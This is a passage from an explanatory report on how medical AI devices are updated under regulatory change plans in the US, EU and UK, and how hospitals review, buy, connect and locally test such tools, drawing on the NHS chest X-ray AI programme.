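While retraining the model, the company discovers that it can also detect skull fractures. This is a new purpose, so the company needs a new application even if the fracture results are excellent. In a similar FDA example, a company has software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays and trains it to find collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one and uses the same images, but the plan did not include it.

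Extending the reader from adults to children would also need a new application. A listed change would very likely need one too if the company made it by a different method. For example, if two radiologists judged the test scans instead of three, the company would no longer be following the protocol that the FDA reviewed.

If a company departs from its plan, the FDA can treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which allows it to seize products or ask a court to stop sales. The company can revise the plan, but it generally needs the FDA to authorise the revision first.

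Companies have already updated devices this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and compared the new version's results for patient subgroups with those of the earlier version.

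### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In the newest count across all specialties, *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

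Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers only devices authorized in 2024, while *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers radiology devices up to April 2026, including those cleared before change control plans existed.

| Count | Devices | With a plan | Share |
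|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues, 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| *Evaluating Transparency*, radiology to April 2026 | 870 | 34 | 3.9% |

These figures can't all be right. The radiology review counts 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone, which, added to the 28 devices from 2024, makes 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Poor records may explain some of the disagreement, since the FDA's database conflicted with its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34 devices in the radiology review. The best estimate is that about one in twenty recent devices has a plan, though the true share could be somewhat higher. Plans are becoming more common, at least in radiology, where about two-thirds of the 34 date from 2025.

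Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake of predetermined change control plans a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers have not yet been identified. Effort may be one of them. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that a plan takes substantial work at the start and that it was still unclear whether companies would release changes faster with one. A company also has to predict what it will want to change, which is difficult for a first product. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, suggests that companies can avoid delaying a launch by adding the plan when they first apply to change the device.

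### European and British equivalents

The EU's AI Act also allows some changes to be approved in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale. The Act exempts changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment, but doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

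European device law has no direct equivalent. It handles changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and oversight by notified bodies. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so the exemption is of little use yet. Even then, device law may still require a manufacturer to get its notified body's agreement to a change.

British law doesn't formally provide for these plans, although the MHRA supports their use. The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* sets out five principles that the agency developed with the FDA and Health Canada. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* describes draft regulations from 2026 that would introduce these plans for software. According to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, a manufacturer could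 make changes within an approved plan without repeated assessments if it had a good quality system, managed the risks and collected data after sale.

A company that sells in all three markets can't simply reuse its American plan. The IMDRF warns that countries differ on which changes need a new application, and that some don't accept plans at all.

### Why language models are harder to plan for

A new scanner is fairly easy to define in advance, but a future version of a language model is much harder to define. In February 2026 the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, researchers and companies to discuss the problem. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not the agency's policy.

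In one case, delegates considered a tool that summarises patients' notes for clinicians. They thought a plan could cover small improvements to the prompt (the written instructions the model receives), but that switching to another version of the underlying model would usually need a fresh assessment. This matters because many medical tools depend on a general model that another company updates on its own schedule. Delegates were also concerned that these updates might not be clearly visible.

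Testing is harder too. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the developer can't just check that the new version's answers match the old ones. For a summary tool, the developer might count invented facts and missing information across several hundred sets of notes. Each count would need its own limit, because a new version could invent fewer facts but leave out more allergies.

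Small changes to a screen can also affect safety. One example from the workshop was a shifted decimal point, which may be a trivial software edit but could change a dose tenfold. Delegates concluded that nobody can judge a change by its technical size alone. They also thought a plan should exclude changes the manufacturer can't monitor adequately, which would probably rule out some changes to language models for now.

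### When an authorised update fails in one hospital

An update can pass every test in its plan and still fail at a particular hospital. The company tested the CT reader at five hospitals, but a sixth may use different scan settings or treat many people who have had brain surgery. The rollback rule offers some protection. If the reader finds only 75% of bleeds at the sixth hospital, there is about an 82% chance that it will miss at least 8 of the first 40 and trigger a rollback. If it still finds 92%, the chance of an unnecessary rollback is about 1%.

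However, the rule works badly in small hospitals. One that sees ten such bleeds a year would need four years to collect 40 cases. Hospitals with similar patients and scanners could pool their results, and each can also retest the tool after an update.

Another option is to adapt the tool to each site. The FDA gives the example of a company that retrains software for ventilator settings to suit particular hospitals and a group of patients for whom the company previously had too little data. This may solve the local problem, but it creates several versions of the same product, and a good result in one hospital is then weaker evidence of how the product will perform in others. The IMDRF notes that some countries may not allow such changes.

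Hospitals also need to know when a tool has changed. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device has an authorised plan, and that they describe changes they have made. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 74% publicly described how users would learn of a change. Of these, 70% relied at least partly on labels or instructions for use, 33% on an on-screen notice and 30% on direct correspondence. A radiologist who uses a tool every day is unlikely to reread its instructions, so a direct message to a named person seems much safer. Yet manufacturers publicly committed to contacting users directly for only about ten of the 43 devices.

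The public summaries are even less helpful about monitoring. *Evaluating Transparency* found that the summaries for radiology devices didn't describe continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain this information, but hospitals can't see them unless the company agrees. A hospital that knew the retraining threshold could check whether its own results were getting close to it.

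Supporters of these plans can reply that a full review doesn't guarantee safety either. The AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Keeping an old version in use can harm patients too. At the British workshop, delegates discussed a skin cancer tool for which there were too few British images of darker skin. A plan could let its developer retrain the tool as more images became available, without applying for approval each time.

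The plan for the CT reader is therefore worth having, but the FDA's authorisation doesn't show whether the update works on a hospital's own patients. The hospital should check the tool when it is notified of a change.

### Supervised use before full approval

A change control plan covers changes to a device that already has approval. Staged authorisation would let hospitals use a new device earlier, under supervision, while its manufacturer collects the evidence for full approval. The National Commission recommended staged authorisation in September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars.

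Under the pathway, which is not yet in operation, a new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after showing that it was safe and worked well in real care. HTN adds that manufacturers could work with healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI, with extra risk controls early on.

Consider an invented tool that is meant to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. One possible sequence would be:

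1. At three hospitals, the tool reads every chest X-ray, but a radiologist also reads each one and writes the report.
2. The tool issues reports on X-rays that it considers clearly normal, and a radiologist checks every report within a day.
3. Radiologists check a random tenth of its reports, and more hospitals join, including some with fewer staff.
4. The MHRA reviews the results and decides whether to grant full authorisation.

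Each stage needs a defined end point. For example, the first stage might end once the tool has called 3,000 X-rays normal. If radiologists find no serious abnormality in any of them, the true rate of serious misses is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such X-rays without a serious miss. Supervised use can therefore reveal common faults fairly quickly, but rare ones may appear only after full authorisation.

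The main weakness is that the early hospitals would be unusually well prepared. Their staff might catch errors that a busy hospital with fewer specialists would miss, so good results might not carry over to other hospitals. Adding ordinary hospitals before full authorisation, as in the third stage here, would partly address this. But some of those added would have to be less prepared than the first group, which may conflict with admitting only providers that have shown they are ready.

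Clinicians may also check a tool's output less carefully as they become used to it, according to delegates at the MHRA workshop. A radiologist who has seen 2,000 correct reports may only glance at the next one. The hospital could occasionally insert X-rays with known abnormalities to test whether the checks still work, and watch for a sharp fall in the time radiologists spend on each report.

Public opinion may also limit what the later stages can allow. In spring 2026, the Health Foundation, a British charity, held workshops on AI regulation with 78 members of the public. Participants put accuracy first and considered human oversight critical to using AI. Even after a successful trial, a tool that reports X-rays without human review would be hard to reconcile with that view. The commission also wants the health service to tell patients when it uses AI, which seems especially important before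 full approval.

The MHRA already runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers on difficult regulatory questions. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes the programme's purpose as finding out how current regulation performs in practice and where it could change. The Airlock could help to design staged authorisation, but taking part is not a form of early approval.

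### Approvals that hospitals can share

Each hospital still makes its own checks before it adopts a tool that regulators have approved. Some of these checks should give the same result everywhere. For example, a security flaw in a company's software affects every hospital that buys that version. Other results depend on the hospital, including how accurate the tool is on its patients and who will answer an alert at night.

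Suppose 20 hospitals each spend 100 hours assessing the same tool, including 60 hours on checks that would give the same results at any hospital. If one hospital does these common checks and the other 19 each spend five hours reading its results, the combined total falls from 2,000 hours to 955. In this invented example, sharing saves about half the work, and every hospital still does its local checks in full.

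Four arrangements could save some of this work:

| Arrangement | What hospitals can reuse | What each hospital still has to decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS innovator passport | An earlier NHS assessment of the tool | Whether the tool works with its patients, systems and staff | The government announced it in 2025, for introduction over two years |
| Framework contract | Supplier checks and standard terms | Whether it needs the tool, and on what local terms | In routine use |
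| Standing ethics protocol | Ethics approval for a type of silent trial | Whether a new trial fits the protocol | Up to each institution and its ethics committee |
| Fast review | A short list of checks for low-risk tools | Whether the tool really is low-risk | Up to each institution |

The innovator passport is meant to let NHS organisations adopt a technology without repeating compliance checks that another has already done. This is sensible, but an assessment can go out of date. A passport for version 3 of the CT reader doesn't establish that version 4 is safe, even if the company made the change under an authorised plan. Each passport should name the version assessed, the type of hospital that tested it and the changes that would require a new assessment.

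A passport also wouldn't remove a hospital's legal responsibility to its patients, so a cautious hospital might repeat the checks in case a court later asks why it relied on another hospital's. It would have less reason to repeat them if it could read the full assessment and see who had signed it. A pass mark alone would be much less useful, because the earlier hospital might have accepted a risk that the next one can't manage. For the same reason, the collection of shared practice that the National Commission recommended should include the problems hospitals had with a tool.

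Framework contracts are the most established of the four. A central purchasing body runs one competition, checks the suppliers and agrees the main terms, and hospitals then buy under those terms. This saves legal and purchasing work and can help small hospitals in particular. But a supplier's place on a framework provides little evidence about clinical performance. It shows that the supplier met the entry conditions, which may not cover how many false alarms its tool raises on a given ward.

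A standing ethics protocol would suit silent trials, because many of them follow the same pattern. An ethics committee could approve the pattern once, with conditions on which data the team uses, who can see them and how long the trial lasts. The team would then submit a short form for each new tool, showing that the trial meets the conditions. British ethics committees already do something similar for research databases, where one approval can cover many later projects.

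In a silent trial, where the tool's output is hidden from staff, the tool may flag a patient in danger whom they have missed. If the team acts on the alert, the trial is no longer silent, but ignoring a warning that may be right is hard to defend. There is a good argument for not acting on a tool not yet shown to be reliable in that hospital, since false alarms can also cause harm. A standing protocol should settle in advance whether to act on such alerts and send unusual cases, such as tools for suicide risk, to the full committee.

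Some hospitals may not know whether a silent trial needs research ethics approval, because they could also regard it as a check on the quality of their own service. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) told the National Commission that organisations need more clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Without that clarity, two hospitals could run the same trial under different rules, and neither could easily reuse the other's approval.

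Fast review would sort tools into risk tiers by the harm they could do, and a tool's tier would set how much review it gets. A program that formats a clinic's letters might need only a privacy and security check, while a sepsis score would go to the full committee. This would leave the committee more time for tools that could injure someone.

A tool can end up in the wrong tier, as Britain's self-registered Class I devices show. According to HTN, the National Commission found that self-registration has left the risks and benefits of many AI products poorly understood. A hospital can reduce the risk of misclassification by having its own staff choose the tier and listing in advance the changes that end a tool's fast-track status. If the letter program began suggesting diagnoses, for example, it would need a full review before anyone used that feature.

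## How a hospital chooses, buys and connects a tool

Each hospital has to decide whether to use a tool, even when a regulator has authorised it and another hospital has checked it. The decision usually involves a committee, a contract and months of technical work.

A hypothetical request illustrates the steps. The emergency department of a 400-bed hospital takes about 8,000 adult chest X-rays a year at night, when no radiologist is on site. The emergency doctor looks at each image, and a radiologist writes the formal report the next morning. Twice last year, a doctor missed a collapsed lung, which can be fatal, and sent the patient home. A senior doctor in the department has seen a demonstration of software that detects collapsed lungs and wants the hospital to buy it.

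### From a clinical problem to a request

This request starts with a product, but it should start with the problem. Angus Ramsay, who led a large study of AI in English hospitals, recommends that managers do this in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Here the problem is that no specialist reads X-rays at night. The hospital could use software or pay radiologists elsewhere to read the images remotely, and the radiologists would also notice pneumonia and broken ribs.

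An intake form makes the requester work through this. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), from an American industry group, puts a written justification before any evaluation of vendors and supplies a template for it. For the X-ray software, a form might ask:

- What goes wrong now, and how often?
- What will staff do after an alert that they don't do today?
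- What else could solve the problem?
- Which patients and which use does the tool's authorisation cover?
- What data will leave the hospital, and where will they go?
- Who will be responsible for the tool, and who will pay for it after the first year?
- What result would make the hospital stop using it?

The form's question about what staff will do is probably the best way to expose a weak request. In this case, the emergency doctor would look at the image again and phone the on-call radiologist, who can open it at home. If the radiologists haven't agreed to take those calls, the request isn't ready. A busy doctor may copy the answers from the company's brochure, so it helps if an analyst spends an hour filling in the form with the doctor.

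### Sorting requests by risk

A short rule can sort requests into risk tiers:

1. If the output doesn't affect the diagnosis, treatment or urgency of any particular patient, the tool is low-risk.
2. If it does, and a wrong or missing output could lead to death or lasting harm before anyone would normally notice, the tool is high-risk. Otherwise it is medium-risk.
3. A tool moves up one tier if it acts without a clinician's confirmation, or if the hospital plans to use it outside its authorised purpose.

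| Tool | Why it falls there | Tier | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of how many people will miss X-ray appointments each day | It changes staffing but not any patient's care | Low | Privacy and security check, then a manager's approval within two weeks |
| Estimate of a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | It affects a diagnosis, but a radiologist compares each estimate with the image, and treatment can wait | Medium | Two committee members review the evidence, and analysts test it on stored local X-rays |
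| Night-time alert for collapsed lungs | A miss could be fatal, and a doctor may find the lack of an alert reassuring | High | Full committee, local validation, silent trial and limited launch |

The tier depends on what the hospital does with the output. Suppose the X-ray clinic started double-booking patients who were forecast to miss their appointments. The forecast would then affect how quickly those patients got their scans, and they might well be the ones with the worst transport or the least flexible jobs. The clinic would have to resubmit the forecasting tool as at least medium-risk.

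The requester shouldn't choose the tier, because a lower tier means less work. The patient safety team is a better choice, since the rule depends on judging what staff would "normally notice".

### Who sits on the committee and what it can refuse

In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, issued guidance on AI. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, a law firm's summary, the governing group should have technical expertise, ideally in AI. It should also include clinical, operational, IT, compliance, privacy, security and patient safety staff, along with people who reflect the populations affected. For the X-ray software, the members could divide the work like this:

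| Member | Evidence to ask for | A good reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor and radiologist | Results on emergency patients, including small collapses that are easy to miss | Nobody is free to act on the alert at night |
| Data analyst | Sensitivity and specificity for each patient group, and how the company tested for bias | The company won't allow a test on local X-rays |
| IT and security staff | A diagram of where images go, and a recent security assessment | The hospital can't secure the connection |
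| Privacy officer or lawyer | What data the company keeps, and why | The company insists on using identifiable images for other products |
| Patient safety lead | A list of ways the tool could fail, and what would catch each one | Staff couldn't tell that the tool had stopped working |
| Finance and purchasing staff | The cost over five years, including staff time | There is no money after the pilot |
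| Patient representative | The wording of the notice to patients | Patients have nobody to ask about a result |

Suppose two companies reply, and 80 of the 8,000 patients have a collapsed lung. Product A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so it catches 72 of them and raises about 240 false alarms a year. Product B has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, so it catches 76 and raises about 790 false alarms, more than two a night. With product B, the emergency department would wake a radiologist about 550 more times a year to find four more patients. A committee that compared only sensitivity would choose product B, but with so many false alarms, the radiologists might stop answering the calls within months.

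A committee can't treat good evidence for one company's product as evidence for a competitor's. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports on a comparison of commercial tools that look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Some found more tumours than radiologists did, but often with many more false positives, and the tools frequently flagged different patients.

The committee can usually approve a tool in stages or only for certain uses. For product A, it might approve a silent trial and then a night-time pilot in adults, but refuse daytime use because a radiologist already reads daytime X-rays within the hour. It also needs the authority to turn down a tool that a department head wants or a donor has offered to pay for.

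Some tools come into use without anyone requesting them. The supplier of the electronic health record may add a prediction in a routine update, and because the hospital hasn't bought anything, no one fills in a request form. Katten notes that the American guidance covers these embedded tools as well as tools a hospital buys or builds. A committee has much less control over a doctor who consults a chatbot on their own phone, though it can set a rule and offer an approved alternative.

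### What the contract should cover

A hospital has the most influence over a vendor just before signing the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides sample contract language, which should help hospitals without a specialist lawyer.

Before each update, the hospital needs notice, the new version's test results and enough time to repeat its own checks. Companies that run one version in the cloud for all customers may be unable to let one hospital keep the old version. In that case, the hospital should at least have the right to switch the tool off without penalty while it tests the new one.

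According to Katten, the American guidance says the agreement should define what the company may do with the data and keep the amount of data to a minimum. It should also forbid the company to re-identify patients, impose security duties on third parties and let the hospital audit compliance. The X-ray hospital would have to decide whether the company may train future products on its images and, if so, what the hospital gets in return.

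If the contract lets the hospital stop paying when the tool's sensitivity drops to 80% or lower, it is fairer to measure sensitivity over a year than over a quarter. The hospital sees only about 20 collapsed lungs a quarter, and a tool that still has its promised sensitivity of 90% would miss at least four of them about one quarter in eight. Over a full year of 80 cases, the chance of such a false result is below 1%. The contract should also let the hospital suspend the tool immediately if a miss injures someone, and should say who collects the figures, since the company may not know the final diagnoses.

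Exit terms cover how much notice either side must give, how the company returns or deletes data, and whether the hospital keeps the logs it would need to answer a later claim. The Nuffield Trust reports that one English hospital organisation had to stop using its chest X-ray tool because the supplier went bankrupt. A bankrupt company is unlikely to honour a contract term such as six months' support, so the hospital also needs a plan for working without the tool.

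### Connecting the tool to hospital systems

Hospitals store scans in a picture archive, and a separate radiology information system holds the requests, worklists and reports. Nearly all modern scanners use a standard format called DICOM, which combines the image with labels such as the patient's age and the part of the body. Record systems exchange other data, such as laboratory results, through the HL7 family of standards, including a newer one called FHIR. For the X-ray software, the connection would work roughly like this:

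1. The X-ray machine sends the image to the archive.
2. A routing program reads the labels, picks out chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department, and sends a copy to the company's software.
3. The software returns a marked copy, which the archive stores beside the original.
4. A message to the radiology system moves the case up the worklist, and another alerts the emergency doctor.

Standard formats make it easier to connect a tool but don't guarantee that two systems will work together, because hospitals and manufacturers label images differently. Suppose an old portable machine takes a fifth of the night's chest X-rays and labels them "thorax", but the routing program only forwards images labeled "chest" to the software. The software still detects 90% of the collapsed lungs in the images it receives, but only 72% of the night's total. Nobody gets an error message, so to find the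 problem the IT team has to compare the number of eligible X-rays with the number the software processed.

Old equipment also causes problems. An archive may not display the marked copy properly. A workstation may run an operating system that no longer gets security updates, and if the hospital has isolated it from the internet for that reason, it can't send images to a cloud service.

The security review covers both the company and the connection. At a minimum, the American guidance calls for encryption of stored and transmitted data, strict access controls, regular security assessments and a plan for incidents. The reviewers should also ask how the company's engineers log in for maintenance. If the hospital cuts its outside connections during a cyberattack, the screen must show that the software is offline, because a doctor could otherwise take the lack of an alert to mean that the lung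 is fine.

### The AI inventory

Once the software is connected, the hospital adds it to its AI inventory. The entry needs the product and version, its permitted use, the risk tier, the accountable person, the systems it connects to, and the dates of the last local test, the next review and the end of the contract. The hospital can then find every affected tool within minutes when a company announces a fault or the radiology department replaces its archive.

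Any list that depends on people filling in forms will miss embedded features and tools that staff adopted by themselves. The hospital can find some of these by asking all its software suppliers at renewal whether their products now contain AI. Governance slides from the Coalition for Health AI, published by CHCANYS (2026), an association of community health centres in New York State, place an inventory of tools already in use before writing a policy. This order seems right, because a committee can't sensibly write rules for tools it doesn't know about.

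### The Joint Commission guidance and certification

The Joint Commission wrote its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a membership body of nearly 3,000 organisations that include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025 as the first product of their partnership. It has seven elements, which Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarise:

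| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up a mixed group to select and oversee tools, and report to the hospital's board |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Protect data, tell patients when AI affects their care, and get consent where relevant |
| Data security and data use | Encrypt data, control and log access, and prepare for incidents |
| Quality monitoring | Get test results from vendors, then keep testing, more often for tools closer to patient care |
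| Reporting of safety events | Share events confidentially, without identifying patients, through independent bodies |
| Risk and bias assessment | Look for risks and bias before and after launch, using local data |
| Education and training | Train staff for their roles, and give them guidance on each tool |

Palmieri and colleagues think the guidance leaves many difficult decisions to hospitals. For example, it says patients should hear about AI "when appropriate", but not whether every radiology report needs a notice. They also doubt that small hospitals can comply. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and these hospitals may lack the expertise and budget for an independent bias audit.

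The guidance is voluntary, and when Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made it part of the accreditation that hospitals need to bill insurers. Judges may still look to respected guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care, so a hospital that couldn't afford to follow it might be more exposed to a negligence claim. Palmieri and colleagues note, though, that courts may take limited resources into account.

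In 2026 the Coalition for Health AI published governance playbooks with more practical detail. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight subjects: policy, organisational structure, resources, management of a tool through its life, risk and impact assessment, data, third parties such as vendors, and education and feedback. More than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres and academic hospitals, helped develop the playbooks.

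About a week later, in June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI for US hospitals and health systems. It covers five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, evaluation of safety and effectiveness, and transparency and training (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The Joint Commission certifies the organisation. It doesn't test the AI products or, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), judge whether a particular use is appropriate. A vendor therefore can't truthfully call its tool certified just because a certified hospital uses it.

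Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. It is unclear how many others have earned it since.

In *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), the network's chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the certification assessment. The assessor picked a tool from the inventory and asked for everything related to it, including the vendor contract, evaluation data and risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff whether they knew about the tool and how they used it. An emergency nurse replied that its output was one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

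This method is better than reading policies because it can reveal a gap between the paperwork and what happens on a ward. However, an assessor who chooses from the inventory can't choose a tool that the hospital left out. Klein's account also comes from a network that passed. The programme is too new for anyone to have shown that patients are safer in certified hospitals.

### How the NHS bought AI for chest scans

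The best evidence on buying clinical AI comes from England. In 2023 NHS England set up a £21 million fund to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, which run its general hospitals. Twelve regional imaging networks were to choose the tools, and the trusts would install them. A team led from University College London studied the programme and published its first results in September 2025. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, draws on 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents from ten of the networks.

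The timetable slipped badly. The team studied three networks in depth:

| | Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Trusts start using the tool | From December 2023 | September–December 2024 | July–December 2024 | January 2025 |

The first trusts in the programme started in April or May 2024 (the team's two reports differ). By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools in patient care. That number had risen to 43 by June 2025, but about a third of the trusts still weren't using the tools a year and a half after the planned start.

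Choosing a product caused some of the delay. Each network received between four and nine bids, and panel members had to read large amounts of technical material. Several felt they could not tell the bids apart. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that quality counted for 40% to 80% of the score and price for 20% to 50%. Equality was also a criterion, but it rarely affected the result, and some staff regarded it as box-ticking. Panel members thought demonstrations on their own imaging systems would have helped. Sixteen companies bid across the ten networks, and only two were chosen.

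Losing bidders then questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts, so some appointed one trust to lead, while in others every trust signed its own. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reports that contracting overran by four to ten months.

Installation was slow because trusts had different imaging systems and approval forms. Many wouldn't or couldn't accept another organisation's paperwork, and some governance committees met infrequently. One network had already moved its trusts to the same IT systems and could do much of the connection work once. Another used the programme to start the same move, which delayed its AI but should make the next tool easier to install. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found the work easier. Elsewhere, clinicians and IT staff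 did the work on top of their normal jobs, during a busy winter.

The original plan may have been unrealistic, since it allowed only about a month between signing a contract and treating patients. The study can't show how much each cause contributed, and it covers a programme with national money and support. A hospital buying alone would avoid arguments within a network but would have less help.

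### Whether the chest tools were worth it

The later evaluation, which the Nuffield Trust published in March 2026, had mixed findings. The AI prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer, where the researchers could measure this. The other 10% presumably risked waiting longer because other cases moved ahead of them. Results varied between trusts for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, and many trusts lacked the data to monitor the AI's effect. NHS England apparently hadn't considered whether sites could do this monitoring when it chose which ones to fund.

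A randomised trial in five NHS trusts gives stronger evidence about using these tools to move abnormal X-rays up the radiologist's queue. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. Patients didn't get a cancer diagnosis any sooner, probably because follow-up scans and appointments took as long as before. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays requested by British GPs.

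The trial doesn't rule out other uses. The AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and expert review found something that needed action in about a quarter of these cases. Using the AI to double-check reports may therefore be more useful than using it to reorder the queue, although the AI may have missed some of these findings.

Three months after the trial, the UK government announced another £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls the technology "proven" but doesn't mention the trial. It reports that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously". The four-day figure seems to be an average for all scans, set against an earlier figure for only the hardest ones. Eight of the ten networks in the earlier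 study had chosen tools partly to prioritise cases, so the remaining trusts have to decide whether to buy that function at all.

### What it costs and who pays

Divided equally, the first £21 million comes to about £318,000 per trust. This is an average grant and doesn't show what a tool costs, because trusts differ in size and the companies' prices are confidential. Ramsay and colleagues could still identify the types of cost and who paid them:

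| Cost | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Set-up, a charge per scan, maintenance and subscription | Mostly the contract, which the national fund supported |
| Extra computers, storage and connection work | Usually the trust's existing IT budget |
| Training | The imaging department, which got no extra money for the time |
| Safety and governance documents | The trust's existing specialists |
| Project management | Often clinicians or IT staff, on top of their other work |

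The Nuffield Trust describes the set-up costs as quite modest for a radiology department but warns of notable gaps in the figures, because trusts compiled them afterwards. The team's health economists found that the AI lowered overall costs and improved health, but the health gain was negligible. The case for buying therefore rests mainly on savings, which were estimated from incomplete cost figures. Some of the savings would also go to other departments. If an earlier diagnosis avoids an expensive cancer treatment, the cancer service saves money while the imaging department pays for the software.

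Published studies of AI tools often leave out the cost of adoption. AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* describes a review of 31 studies of radiology AI, nearly all of which found the tools cost-effective. Fewer than half included adoption costs, and only one followed patients' long-term outcomes. A finance director would be right to ask for a new calculation that includes the hospital's own staff time.

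In the United States, the hospital generally pays for the tool and the committee. Palmieri and colleagues expect that following the guidance will require substantial new investment, and suggest that continuous monitoring may be among the largest expenses.

### Whether committees are too slow or too lenient

Clinicians complain that review committees hold up useful tools, and the English timetable supports their complaint. When a committee meets every two months, a request can wait two months before anyone looks at the evidence. If the tool prevents deaths, some patients will die because of the delay.

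Others complain that committees approve tools without testing them. The American surveys support this complaint, since they found that many hospitals didn't consistently check the predictive AI they used. England's programme expanded even though NICE, the country's health advisory body, had been cautious. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays*, NICE recommended that centres already using AI on GP patients' chest X-rays continue only under an evaluation framework and alongside a clinician's review.

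The second complaint looks more serious, because little of the delay in England came from testing. Trusts lost time to contracts, incompatible forms, supplier disputes and IT differences. One trust sped up its approval by having its clinical safety officer review the hazards during an extended project meeting, so the review no longer caused a separate wait. The trial also suggests that GP patients lost little while trusts waited for AI to reorder the queue. But nobody has compared patients' outcomes in hospitals with strict and lenient committees, so this judgement rests mostly on one programme.

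Palmieri and colleagues object to thousands of hospitals each evaluating the same products. Hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, because they can rely on a state licence. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories that would test algorithms for everyone. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members could entrench the biggest vendors. Central testing would save a great deal of work, but it couldn't detect that the X-ray hospital's portable machine uses the wrong label.

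Until something like that exists, a committee can at least set itself deadlines. For a high-risk tool, it might promise to decide within six weeks whether to allow a silent trial, then let the trial run as long as necessary. It could also publish how long its reviews take and how many requests it refuses, so the hospital's board can see whether either complaint is justified.

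## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A vendor's accuracy figures describe patients in other hospitals. To validate a tool locally, a hospital normally tests it on the hospital's own past records and then runs a silent trial on live data.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example of why local testing matters. Epic supplies the model with its electronic health record. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each adult patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

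### Why results change from one hospital to another

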